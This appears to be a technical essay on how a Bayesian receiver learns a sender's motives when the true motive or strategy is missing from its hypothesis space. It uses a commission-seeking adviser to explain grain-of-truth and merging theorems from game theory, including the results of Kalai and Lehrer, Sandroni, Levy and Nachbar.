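# Learning another agent's motives when the true motive is missing from the model: misspecified hypothesis spaces and the grain-of-truth requirement

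## A receiver's model of a sender

Learning another agent's motives means inferring what it wants from what it does. A client does this with a financial adviser, and a household robot does it with the person it assists. Economists, statisticians and cognitive scientists often describe the learner as a Bayesian, who starts with a list of possible explanations, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The true explanation may not be on the list, in which case the learner keeps updating and divides its confidence among the explanations it has. For example, if an adviser slants every recommendation to earn a private payment and the client's list omits that possibility, the client may conclude that the adviser is careless, or is honest but has unusual tastes, or may blame someone else.

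Game theory and statistics both bear on the problem. Game theorists study when a player can learn to predict the other players, and their answers depend on whether the player's initial beliefs allow for what the others actually do. Statisticians study what a Bayesian learner comes to believe when every hypothesis it considers is false.

### The commission adviser

The *sender* is the agent who produces reports, offers or actions, and the *receiver* is the agent who learns from them. For example, a client (the receiver) visits an adviser (the sender) many times, and on each visit the adviser recommends product A or product B. The adviser knows which product suits the client better that day, but the client finds out only later, if at all. The adviser also earns a commission on one of the products and secretly favours that product.

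The adviser's *motive*, or goal, is whatever explains the recommendations, which here is the wish to earn commissions. A *strategy* is more detailed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a map from everything a player has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. "Recommend B every time" is a strategy, and so is "recommend B unless the client complained last time, in which case recommend whatever suits the client".

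One motive can produce many strategies. An adviser who wants commissions might push the product that pays them from the first day, push it only on clients who never check, or give a year of excellent advice first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the last strategy. The receiver must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the sender's reliability only from actions. The sender therefore benefits from building a reputation by behaving reliably, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it.

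### Bayes' rule and the hypothesis that is not there

The client's *hypothesis space* is the set of explanations of the adviser to which the client gives some positive probability before the first visit. That starting probability is the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what the client then observes, and the *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the client has taken the observation into account. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

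$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses in the space, and it makes the posteriors sum to one. The tutorial in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the update into two steps. The first sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and the second scales up the rest by a common factor. The remaining possibilities therefore keep their old ratios to one another. Evidence changes the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more probable under one than under the other.

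If $P(H) = 0$, the numerator is zero whatever the likelihood is, so the posterior is zero even if $H$ predicted the evidence with certainty and every rival hypothesis gave it almost no probability. The posterior after one visit is the prior for the next, so it stays zero after every later visit. A client who gives the commission hypothesis no probability will therefore never come to suspect it, however often the adviser recommends B.

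People rarely assign a hypothesis probability zero on purpose. More often they never think of it, as when the idea of a commission never occurs to a client. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) argue in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that the result is the same, because a hypothesis outside the set under consideration has, in effect, probability zero, and Bayes' rule cannot add it. Their example is a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant kitchen with paper strips. She assumes the strips are perfect, and expects 1% of dishes to carry salmonella if the kitchen is clean and 20% if it is dirty. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive.

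That result has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about three in ten thousand if it is dirty. If the inspector began undecided, she should now think the kitchen more than three million times more likely to be dirty than clean. But the result is very improbable under both hypotheses. An obvious third hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated and turn positive on anything, makes five positives out of five certain. As long as she leaves it off her list, she will blame the cook for a fault in the strips and be almost certain that she is right.

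In the story she does think of the strips, and stops ordering food, but Bayes' rule did not give her that hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn remark that people typically add a hypothesis after seeing evidence that was improbable under all the existing ones, and they leave the decision to add one outside their model. They include a *catch-all* hypothesis, which amounts to "none of the above" and has a positive prior with no definite value. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes its prior probability from the catch-all, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. But nobody can say what "none of the above" predicts, so the inspector can still compare the probabilities of dirty and clean but can no longer put a number on either. Likewise, a client who adds "or something else is going on" keeps an open mind but can't say which product would be recommended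 in that case.

A more direct remedy would be to forbid zero probabilities. Some philosophers defend a norm called regularity, under which every logically consistent proposition gets a probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the standard objection, which concerns a coin of unknown bias. Someone who spreads belief evenly over all biases between 0 and 1 gives probability zero to the coin's being exactly fair, which seems reasonable. This zero is much less harmful than the client's, though. Every interval around one half, however narrow, has positive probability, so evidence from a fair coin can concentrate belief as close to the truth as anyone likes. The client's zero is harmful mainly when nothing else in the hypothesis space behaves much like a commission-seeking adviser.

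### Bias, noise and misfit

Suppose the adviser names a figure $r$ for what a product is worth, and the true worth is $\theta$. Then

$$r = \theta + b + \varepsilon .$$

The *bias* $b = \mathbb{E}[r - \theta]$ is the systematic part of the error, such as the effect of a commission. The *noise* $\varepsilon$ is the unpredictable part, such as careless mistakes, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]$. If the client averages $n$ independent figures from the same adviser for the same product, the variance of the noise falls to $\sigma^2/n$, but the bias is unchanged.

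*Precision* is the inverse of the variance that the receiver attributes to a source, $\Pi = 1/\hat\sigma^2$. The hat marks the variance as the receiver's estimate, which may be far from the real value. The higher a source's precision, the more it moves the receiver's beliefs. The literature also uses the word in *policy precision*, which in *Polyphonic Intelligence* (2026) is the parameter governing how randomly an agent chooses among its own plans. An agent with high policy precision commits firmly to the plan it rates best. This has no bearing on how much it trusts any source.

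A receiver that estimates a sender's precision can easily mishandle bias by treating a biased sender as an imprecise one. In *A World unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) propose that evolution has given people a prior belief that other people's mental states resemble their own. On their account, people come to treat a partner whose responses keep surprising them as an imprecise source, and attend less to that partner. They cite an experiment in which 12-month-old infants pointed less and less for an adult who ignored what they were pointing at. This behaviour fits the proposal, but an infant who had judged the adult unwilling to help would presumably also stop pointing.

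Lowering their estimate of the adviser's precision gives the client some protection, but it wastes information that a client who knew about the lean toward B could use. That client could subtract the lean, and could also treat a recommendation of A as unusually good evidence for A, because the adviser made it despite leaning toward B.

Two more quantities measure how badly a hypothesis fits. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver had given to what it then observed, $-\ln P(o)$. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and an event with probability one in a hundred about 4.6. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) compares a whole hypothesis $Q$ with the true distribution $P$:

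$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln P(o) - \ln Q(o)\right].$$

The average is over data drawn from the true distribution $P$, so the divergence is the extra surprisal per observation, in the long run, for someone who believes $Q$. It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ agree, and infinite if $Q$ assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under $P$.

A hypothesis space is *misspecified* when it does not contain the process that generates the data. Its *best-fitting hypothesis* is then the member with the smallest KL divergence from that process, which means only that its predictions are the closest in the space. For example, the hypothesis that best predicts a corrupt adviser's recommendations may describe an honest adviser.

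### A model that contains another mind

Some of the work on this problem comes from *active inference*, a theory in which agents perceive, learn and act by minimising variational free energy, an upper bound on surprisal. Every such agent has a *generative model*. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, describes this model as a prior over hidden states of the world combined with a likelihood, which gives the probability that each state would cause a given sensory input. The agent cannot observe hidden states and has to infer them. The *generative process* is the part of the world that actually produces the input, and it need not resemble the model.

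Other people's goals and beliefs are hidden states too. A generative model contains a model of another mind when some of its hidden states represent what the other agent wants or believes, and its predictions of that agent's behaviour depend on those states. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives a compact version in which the receiver works out how likely the action would be from each internal state the sender might be in, then averages these likelihoods, weighting each by how probable the receiver thinks that state is. The average can include only states that the receiver's model represents.

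Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents of this sort. Each one keeps separate beliefs about its own situation, the world, the other agent's situation, and what the other agent believes about the world. In one test, two agents had to swap corners of a three-by-three grid, and the shortest path for both ran through the centre. When neither agent had a model of the other, they collided there and got stuck. When one of them had such a model, it expected the other to take the centre and walked around. Pitliya and colleagues point out that the other agent may run on an entirely different generative model. But in this test the modelling agent was right about where the other wanted to go, so its success is weak evidence of what happens when the modelled goal is wrong.

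Such models can nest. The client may think about what the adviser wants, or about what the adviser thinks the client suspects, and so on. The number of levels is called the *depth of mentalising*. An adviser who reasons one level deeper than the client can anticipate the client's suspicions and plan for them.

A receiver can sometimes notice that its model is wrong. According to *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025), an agent whose generative model is wrong in a way that matters cannot bring free energy down to a satisfactory level, and active inference then calls for further steps, such as comparing whole models or learning a new structure. This works well for the food inspector, whose five positives were extremely improbable given everything she believed. It works less well for the client, because once "this adviser is careless" is in the hypothesis space, each bad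 recommendation is only mildly surprising. The sign that the model is wrong is that the mistakes all favour the same product, and a client who counts mistakes without noting which product each one favoured will never see it.

### The right strategy and the right motive

A receiver's model can include the sender's true strategy but not its true motive, or the motive but not the strategy. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that a scientific hypothesis enters Bayes' rule only as a set of probabilities for the data, without the theory that motivated it. A motive is like that theory, in that it can affect the receiver's posterior only through the strategies the receiver expects it to produce.

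Suppose a client believes that the adviser recommends product B on four visits out of five because he sincerely admires it. If the adviser does recommend B at that rate, but for the commission, the client will predict the recommendations very well and be wrong about the reason for them. The mistake may do no harm until the situation changes in a way that the strategy does not cover. If a regulator banned commissions, for example, this client would expect the recommendations to stay the same, while someone who knew the motive would expect them to shift.

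Suppose a client does suspect a commission, but assumes that an adviser on commission always recommends the product that pays it. The real adviser is subtler and occasionally recommends the other product. The client's commission hypothesis gave that recommendation zero probability, so the first time it happens, the probability of the hypothesis falls to zero and, by the argument above, never recovers. The client's model included the right motive but was still misspecified, because it left out the way the adviser actually pursued that motive.

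The game-theoretic results concern strategies. A prior contains a *grain of truth* when it gives positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. *Absolute continuity* is a weaker condition: every event that has positive probability under the true strategies must also have positive probability under the receiver's belief. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players whose beliefs meet this weaker condition come to predict the future play of a repeated game accurately. A player can make these predictions and still be wrong about what the others want.

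### Three ways to fail

The adviser's true motive may be missing from the client's model. If the client considers only how competent the adviser is, and never that the adviser might be earning a commission, the client has to explain everything the adviser does by some degree of competence. More data of the same kind will only move probability among the wrong explanations, so the client needs a larger hypothesis space.

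Learning can also fail when the model includes the true motive, if that motive produces the same behavior as another one. If the product with the commission also happens to suit the client best, an honest adviser and one who is after the commission make identical recommendations. Both hypotheses then give every observation the same probability, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value for as long as the recommendations match. Enlarging the hypothesis space does not help. The client needs a situation in which the two motives would lead to different advice, and a sender who is building a reputation of the kind Sobel described will try to keep such situations rare until one offers a gain large enough to justify losing that reputation.

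A receiver can also recognise the motive too late. Suppose a client considered from the start that an adviser might be motivated by commission. The adviser behaved well for years, then sold the client one ruinous product, and the client's posterior became correct only after the sale. The client's hypothesis space and updating were both sound, but it would have helped to limit how much the client staked on the adviser while the motive was still uncertain. A theorem about the receiver's long-run beliefs does not capture this loss, because those beliefs do eventually become correct.

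## Convergence theorems: learning to predict another player

Theorems about a receiver's long-run beliefs go back to a 1962 result in probability theory by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. They found a condition under which two people who start from different priors, watch the same endless sequence of events and update by Bayes' rule will have forecasts that converge. Game theorists later used this result to show that players can learn to predict one another.

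### When forecasts merge

Let $P$ be the true probability distribution over everything the adviser will ever recommend, given the adviser's strategy, and let $Q$ be the client's belief about the same endless sequence. After $n$ visits, both can be turned into forecasts of the rest of the sequence. Blackwell and Dubins measured the gap between the forecasts by the *total variation distance*,

$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| ,$$

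which is the largest disagreement over the probability of any event $A$. The events include remote ones, such as "B on more than 80% of all future visits". A distance of 0 means complete agreement. A distance of 1 means that some event is certain under one forecast and impossible under the other.

Their theorem is that if $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, then $d_n$ goes to zero with $P$-probability one. So if the client gives positive probability to everything that has a real chance of happening, the client's forecasts eventually become as good as those of someone who knew the adviser's strategy from the start. Also giving positive probability to things that will never happen does no harm in the long run.

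The proof follows the likelihood ratio $P(x_1,\dots,x_n)/Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite positive number. New observations must then be about equally probable under $P$ and $Q$, because otherwise the ratio would keep changing.

Two learners' forecasts can take a long time to converge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with code, simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. Both spread some belief over every possible bias. In 80 runs, with the coin's bias drawn each time from the sceptic's prior, the average distance between their forecasts was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. If two people are instead certain of different biases, 30% and 75% in the lecture's example, the distance stays at 1 forever because neither considers any other bias possible.

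### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer applied this result to infinitely repeated games, in which the same players meet every round. In each round, the players choose actions simultaneously, see what everyone did, and receive payoffs that depend on all the actions. Players discount later payoffs by a constant factor per round.

Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and plays a *best response*, a strategy with the highest expected payoff under that belief. The belief doesn't have to treat the others as rational, but it must contain a grain of truth or at least satisfy absolute continuity.

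They concluded that players eventually forecast the play of the game accurately, which follows directly from Blackwell and Dubins, and that play comes to resemble an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than some small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching to another strategy. Play comes to resemble an equilibrium because each player best-responds to a forecast, so once the forecasts are nearly right, each player is nearly best-responding to what the others actually do. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, points out that play need not settle on any one equilibrium. It may stay close to the set of approximate equilibria while moving among them indefinitely.

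Kalai and Lehrer's example, which Wyeth and colleagues restate, is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, but both score higher when both cooperate than when both defect. Each player believes that the other follows some strategy $g_t$, which cooperates through round $t$ or until its opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then always defects. These strategies include $g_\infty$, which never defects first.

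The best response to any belief over this list is also on the list. After a defection, every $g_t$ defects forever, so a player can do no better than to defect too. Before that, the only decision is when to stop cooperating, and a player who is fairly sure of a defection in some round will want to defect a round earlier. If both players give every $g_t$ positive prior weight, then each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, whichever strategy on the list the other chooses.

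Suppose a player gives $g_\infty$ a prior of 10% and divides the other 90% among the possible dates of a first defection, with 45% on round 1, 22.5% on round 2, and so on. Each round of cooperation rules out one date. After ten rounds, the remaining dates have a combined prior weight of less than 0.1%, so the posterior on $g_\infty$ is above 99%. If both players are patient enough to risk cooperating in the early rounds, they cooperate forever and become increasingly confident that they will.

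### A limit on total surprise

A grain of truth also limits how badly the receiver can forecast along the way. Suppose the receiver gives the sender's true strategy a prior weight $w$. The receiver's overall forecast is then a mixture, $Q = wP + (1-w)R$, where $R$ combines all the other hypotheses. Levy uses this as a definition of a grain of truth. Since $R$ can only add probability, every sequence satisfies

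$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n) \ge w\,P(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per round. Each term is the receiver's extra surprisal in that round, compared with someone who knew the strategy. The average of the term for round $t$ under the truth, given the history so far, is the KL divergence $D_t$ between the true next-step probabilities and the receiver's. Therefore

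$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[D_t] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The receiver's own actions make no difference to the bound, because the receiver knows its own strategy and those probabilities cancel in the ratio.

If $w = 0.001$, the limit on the expected total loss is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). A forecast that gives 90% to a certain outcome loses about 0.1 nats, so we can call a forecast noticeably bad if its loss is above 0.1. Each such forecast adds at least 0.1 nats to the total, so the expected number of rounds with one is at most about $6.9/0.1 = 69$, even though the game never ends.

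The number of rival hypotheses doesn't appear in the bound, and the prior weight enters only through its logarithm. Halving $w$ adds about 0.7 nats to the bound. If a client gives the adviser's actual strategy a prior weight of one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats, twice the bound for one in a thousand. With $w = 0$ there is no bound. This is a good argument for keeping unlikely strategies in the hypothesis space, because giving a strategy a very small weight raises the bound far less than giving it zero.

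If absolute continuity holds without a grain of truth, the forecasts still converge, but there is no known limit on the total loss. The likelihood ratio settles at a finite value, but that value can't be bounded in advance.

### Motives and untried actions

These theorems are about forecasting actions. If two motives would lead to exactly the same strategy, the client can add their prior weights when computing $w$. This improves the client's forecasts but doesn't show which motive is the real one.

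Kalai and Lehrer's theorem has a corollary about motives. Suppose each player's payoffs are private, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and all players start in an equilibrium of this larger game. Levy mentions sequential auctions, where bidders don't know what the object is worth to their rivals but can watch them bid. Everyone's model then includes every possible motive and the strategy that goes with it. Kalai and Lehrer showed that the players eventually play almost as they would if they knew one another's payoffs. But they may never learn what those payoffs are, even though this setting is about as favourable as a receiver could have.

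A player can also forecast play accurately and still be badly wrong about what the other player would have done had play gone differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player using $g_5$ meets one using $g_{20}$. Both cooperate for five rounds, the $g_5$ player defects in round 6, and both defect from round 7 on. The $g_5$ player now forecasts all later play correctly. But it has only seen the other cooperate through round 6, and it will never learn whether, if it had kept cooperating, the other would have defected in round 21, in round 500 or never.

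Errors of this kind can do a receiver serious harm. Suppose a client thinks the adviser will probably quit if anyone audits the accounts, and would hate to lose the adviser. The client never asks for an audit, even though the adviser would have accepted one. The client's prior may well have included the true strategy, but "quits if audited" and "accepts an audit" give the same probability to every unaudited visit, so the client's odds between them never change.

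This situation also satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion about equilibrium, because play looks just like a Nash equilibrium in which the adviser really would quit. Game theorists call this weaker condition a *subjective equilibrium*, where each player best-responds to a belief that is correct about what happens but may be wrong about what would follow an action nobody takes. The theorem gives the client no reason to try the audit, and only a client who thought the information was worth the risk would do so.

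### The late betrayal

The bound on total surprise does not include payoffs, which matters when the adviser can choose when to surprise the client. Suppose the client learns after each visit whether the advice was honest. The client starts with 99% on "always honest" and 1% on "honest for 50 visits, then lies", and the second hypothesis is true. Both hypotheses predict honest advice with certainty for the first 50 visits, so the posterior on the second stays at 1% and the KL loss is zero on each visit. On visit 51 the adviser lies, which the client had given probability 0.01. The surprisal is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, which uses up the entire bound of $\ln(1/0.01)$ at once, and the client's forecasts are perfect from then on.

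Judged by the number of bad forecasts, the client did very well. The bound allowed about 46 visits with a forecast loss above 0.1, and there was only one. Suppose that on visit 51 good advice would earn the client \$5,000 and a lie would cost \$100,000. With a 1% suspicion of a lie, following the advice is worth $0.99 \times 5{,}000 - 0.01 \times 100{,}000 = 3{,}950$ dollars on average, so the client is right to follow it given those beliefs. If both sums were a thousand times larger, the client would still follow the advice and the forecast loss from the lie would still be 4.6 nats, but the lie would cost \$100 million.

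A client who considers more possible dates for the first lie can be worse off when it comes. Suppose the client spreads the same 1% evenly over 100 dates, and the adviser lies on visit 51 as before. Each honest visit eliminates one date, so the client's suspicion falls from 1% at the start to about 0.5% after 50 visits. The client then gives a lie on visit 51 a probability of about one in ten thousand. Although the client has updated correctly, they trust the adviser more just before the lie than they did at the start.

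The reputation-building sender in Sobel's model can exploit this. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy who lies early reveals itself for a small gain, so it does better to imitate the friend until the stakes are high enough. The receiver's hypothesis space always includes the right motive, so adding hypotheses would not help. Low-stakes trials don't help much either, because the enemy behaves like the friend in all of them.

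An enemy who is building a reputation still provides good service in the meantime, and Sobel used this to explain why people can sustain long relationships without binding contracts. If the client above had earned \$5,000 on each of the first 50 visits, the total of \$250,000 would have more than covered the \$100,000 loss. The danger arises when one stake is large compared with everything before it.

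### Strategies with prior probability zero

A receiver can learn to forecast well without a grain of truth. Suppose the adviser recommends B with a fixed probability $\theta$ on every visit, independently, and the client spreads belief evenly over all values of $\theta$. Absolute continuity also fails here, because the long-run share of B is certain to equal $\theta$, yet the client gives that event probability zero. The client's forecasts still become accurate, as Sandroni (1995) observes using a coin of unknown bias at the start of *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*.

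After $k$ recommendations of B in $n$ visits, this client gives B a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next visit, which converges to $\theta$. The total KL loss grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of the number of visits, so the loss per visit approaches zero. For $\theta = 1/2$, the total is about 2.7 nats after 1,000 visits and 3.9 after 10,000.

The client never learns to forecast the infinite future correctly. QuantEcon shows that the total variation distance between this client's forecast of the entire future and the truth stays at 1 forever, because of that one event about the long-run share. Theorists therefore distinguish *strong merging*, in which forecasts of the whole future converge, from *weak merging*, in which forecasts converge over any fixed number of coming rounds.

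Sandroni gives an example of the difference. Two players each get a payoff of 2 if one plays "top" and the other "left", 1 if they play "bottom" and "right", and nothing otherwise. Each thinks the other will play its half of the better pair with some fixed unknown probability. In the simplest version, each has a uniform prior over that probability, so each starts by expecting the better action with probability 1/2. "Top" and "left" are the best responses whenever the expected probability is above 1/3, so they play them. Their forecasts then rise to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and they play the better pair in every round.

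That is a Nash equilibrium from the first round. Yet each player gave zero probability to the pattern lasting forever, since the product $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \cdots$ is zero. After 99 rounds, each player is 99% sure that the pattern will hold in the next round but gives only a 50% chance that it will last for another hundred.

Sandroni found a necessary and sufficient condition for players to eventually forecast the near future accurately and play as in a Nash equilibrium over that near future. The condition, *almost absolute continuity*, holds when one can replace the players' beliefs with slightly different ones that satisfy absolute continuity. The replacement beliefs must give nearly the same short-run forecasts in almost every situation that arises, and the players' strategies must still be nearly best responses to them. The proof of necessity also assumes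 that players who randomise never give an action an arbitrarily small positive probability. For strong merging, plain absolute continuity is still necessary and sufficient.

In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky relaxed the goal a little further by requiring accurate forecasts only of the near future and allowing lapses, as long as the share of periods with lapses shrinks to zero. They showed that a belief spread around the truth is enough to meet this goal, even where absolute continuity fails.

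These results are reassuring for a receiver whose hypotheses are slightly off, meaning that they give nearly the right probabilities to actions after each history. But a client can easily lack any hypothesis that close. Suppose a client believes that the adviser lies at some fixed rate and spreads belief evenly over all rates. After 50 honest visits, this client gives a lie a probability of 1 in 52. If the adviser then lies on every visit, the client needs 50 lies in a row before expecting a lie half the time. The client in the earlier example, who put 1% on exactly this betrayal, needed only one lie. An adviser who alternated between honesty and lying, with each spell twice as long as the last, would keep the fixed-rate client's forecasts badly wrong forever. Berk's theorem and its successors describe what happens to beliefs when no hypothesis is close.

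### Approximate and exact equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must eventually resemble an *exact* Nash equilibrium. It must over any fixed number of coming rounds, but Levy proved that it need not over the infinite future, even when every player's belief contains a grain of truth.

Levy's counterexample has six players, who each choose L or R in every round. Two of them, C and D, want to match each other. They both choose L in nearly every round, and everyone else then wants L as well. In rare, widely separated rounds they both choose R, and the other four play a game among themselves whose equilibrium depends on what they expect of C. At the $n$-th such round, everyone but C wrongly gives C a small probability $\delta_n^3$ of choosing L. This error lets the four choose L with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta_n$ instead of $\tfrac12$. With $\delta_n = 0.1$, for example, an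 error of one in a thousand about C shifts the four players' probability of choosing L from 50% to 60%.

Levy shrinks $\delta_n$ so that the sum of the cubes $\delta_n^3$ is finite but the sum of the squares $\delta_n^2$ is infinite, for example in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The total error in beliefs is then small enough to preserve the grain of truth. But the statistical evidence that the four players are off balance accumulates with the squares, and it becomes conclusive over an infinite game. For every exact equilibrium, some event has probability 1 under the actual play and probability 0 under the equilibrium.

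This does little harm to a receiver. The players' forecasts still merge with the truth, and each player loses at most a vanishing amount of payoff by playing this way. Levy also notes that the example depends on very special payoffs, and leaves open whether anything similar can happen in typical games or with only two players.

### How much agreement the theorems assume

A more serious complaint is that absolute continuity already assumes most of what the theorems are meant to prove. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) argued this in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, using a new proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem based on bets.

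Suppose Ann is sure that a coin is fair and Ben is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. They agree that Ann pays Ben \$9 on heads and Ben pays Ann \$11 on tails. Ann expects to gain $\tfrac12(11) - \tfrac12(9) = 1$ dollar per toss, and Ben expects to gain $0.6(9) - 0.4(11) = 1$ dollar per toss. If they repeat the bet forever, the law of large numbers makes each of them certain that their own average gain will be a dollar per toss. Ann is therefore certain of something that Ben thinks impossible, so absolute continuity fails.

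Miller and Sanchirico showed how to construct such bets for any two people who keep disagreeing by more than some fixed amount. Lasting disagreement about the next few events always amounts to disagreement about which long-run averages are possible. Assuming absolute continuity therefore means assuming in advance that the two people agree on every conceivable long-run average. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proved a version of the theorem without this assumption, but with the weaker conclusion that either the two forecasts converge or the evidence discredits at least one forecaster.

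Absolute continuity is harmless in a finite problem. Someone who gives every outcome of ten coin tosses the same probability has ruled nothing out. But someone who treats all infinite sequences of tosses alike is certain that the long-run share of heads will be one half, and so has ruled out every other share. Miller and Sanchirico suggest picturing the game as an infinitely branching tree in which each player has written a forecast at every branching point. Bayes' rule makes each player's forecasts consistent with that player's prior, but it doesn't make two players' forecasts alike far out in the tree unless their priors already tied those distant forecasts together.

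Players could avoid the problem by all drawing their strategies from the same countable list and giving every strategy on it positive weight. Miller and Sanchirico reply that the players would first have to agree on one of uncountably many lists, and that this agreement "accomplishes most of the learning by itself". The list must also contain the players' best responses to their own beliefs. Nachbar, and later Foster and Young, showed that this condition is very hard to meet.

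The weaker conditions of Sandroni and of Lehrer and Smorodinsky partly address this. Players who care only about the near future don't need agreement on every long-run average. But they still need hypotheses close to the truth, and the conditions don't explain where those hypotheses come from.

The class of strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct is a better answer to the charge that the list is arbitrary.

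The class contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs over the class. Two players who assume only that the other's strategy belongs to it are therefore assuming very little about each other.

Learning can still be slow under this guarantee. If a receiver halves a strategy's prior weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it, a strategy that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$. The limit on total loss is then 693 nats, which allows more than 6,900 rounds with a loss above 0.1. A client who sees an adviser twice a year won't have that many meetings in a lifetime. Narrower assumptions about the adviser's possible strategies would lower the limit, but they might exclude the strategy the adviser is actually using.

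## Impossibility theorems and classes that contain their own best responses

If the adviser followed a fixed strategy, the client could get a grain of truth by listing enough strategies. But if the adviser is also learning, his strategy depends on what he expects the client to do, and the client's strategy depends on what the client expects of him. Each one's list then has to contain the other's best response, given that the other is learning with the same kind of list.

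### The circle in matching pennies

Suppose that on every visit the adviser pads the fees on either product A or product B, and the client has time to check only one product's statement. The client wins by checking the padded one, and otherwise the adviser wins. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a version in which two people each show a coin and one wins if the coins match. In its only equilibrium, the adviser and the client each choose A or B at random with probability 1/2.

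Suppose each side assumes, like the earlier client, that the other chooses A at a fixed unknown rate, and so gives A a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ choices of A in $n$ visits. The client checks the statement that seems more likely to be padded, and the adviser pads the one that seems more likely to go unchecked. If both break ties in favour of A, the client's first eight choices are AAABBBBB and the adviser's are ABBBBBAA. On the sixth visit, for example, the adviser pads B because he gives the client a 4/7 chance of checking A, but the client was certain to check B and catches him.

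Each player makes a definite choice on every visit, based on the history, rather than choosing with a fixed probability. Each player's actual strategy therefore lies outside the set the other considers. Nachbar (2003) opens *Beliefs in Repeated Games* with a model of this kind and remarks that each player is in effect sure of being the cleverer one.

The client can add the adviser's actual strategy to the list, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why such additions may never end. Adding the strategy changes the client's forecasts and therefore the client's best response, which may now lie outside the adviser's list. If the adviser adds it, his own best response changes, and the client's list is out of date again. Stopping at a fixed depth of mentalising doesn't help against an opponent who reasons one level deeper. The players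 need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

Kalai and Lehrer's list of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma contains its own best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the list loses this property if one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. With some payoffs and discount factors, the best response to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, and no strategy on the enlarged list starts that pattern by itself.

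### Nachbar's theorem

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, if players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough, each player will choose a strategy that the other had ruled out. The 2003 paper strengthens this result and states it as a conflict between three properties of the set of strategies the players consider.

The set is *learnable* if, whenever both players use strategies from it, their forecasts of the next round become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds. It is *consistent* if each player can find in it a strategy as close to a best response as one likes, after every history that the player thinks possible. The remaining property, which Nachbar calls CS for caution and symmetry, has two parts:

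- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the original gives more than some minimum probability.
- For every deterministic strategy of one player, and every rule for translating that player's actions into the other's, the set contains a strategy for the other player that carries out the translation in almost every round.

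The theorem covers two families of games. If neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does), no set has all three properties as long as the players are impatient enough. The same holds at any level of patience if each player's *pure maxmin* payoff is below the *minmax* payoff:

$$\max_{a_1}\min_{a_2} u_1(a_1,a_2) \;<\; \min_{\alpha_2}\max_{\alpha_1} u_1(\alpha_1,\alpha_2),$$

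where $a$ stands for a definite action and $\alpha$ for a possibly random one. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0 in the fees game, the left side is 0, because the adviser can beat any definite choice. The right side is 1/2, because an adviser who has to commit to his probabilities first can do no better than half and half. The prisoner's dilemma escapes, since defecting is dominant.

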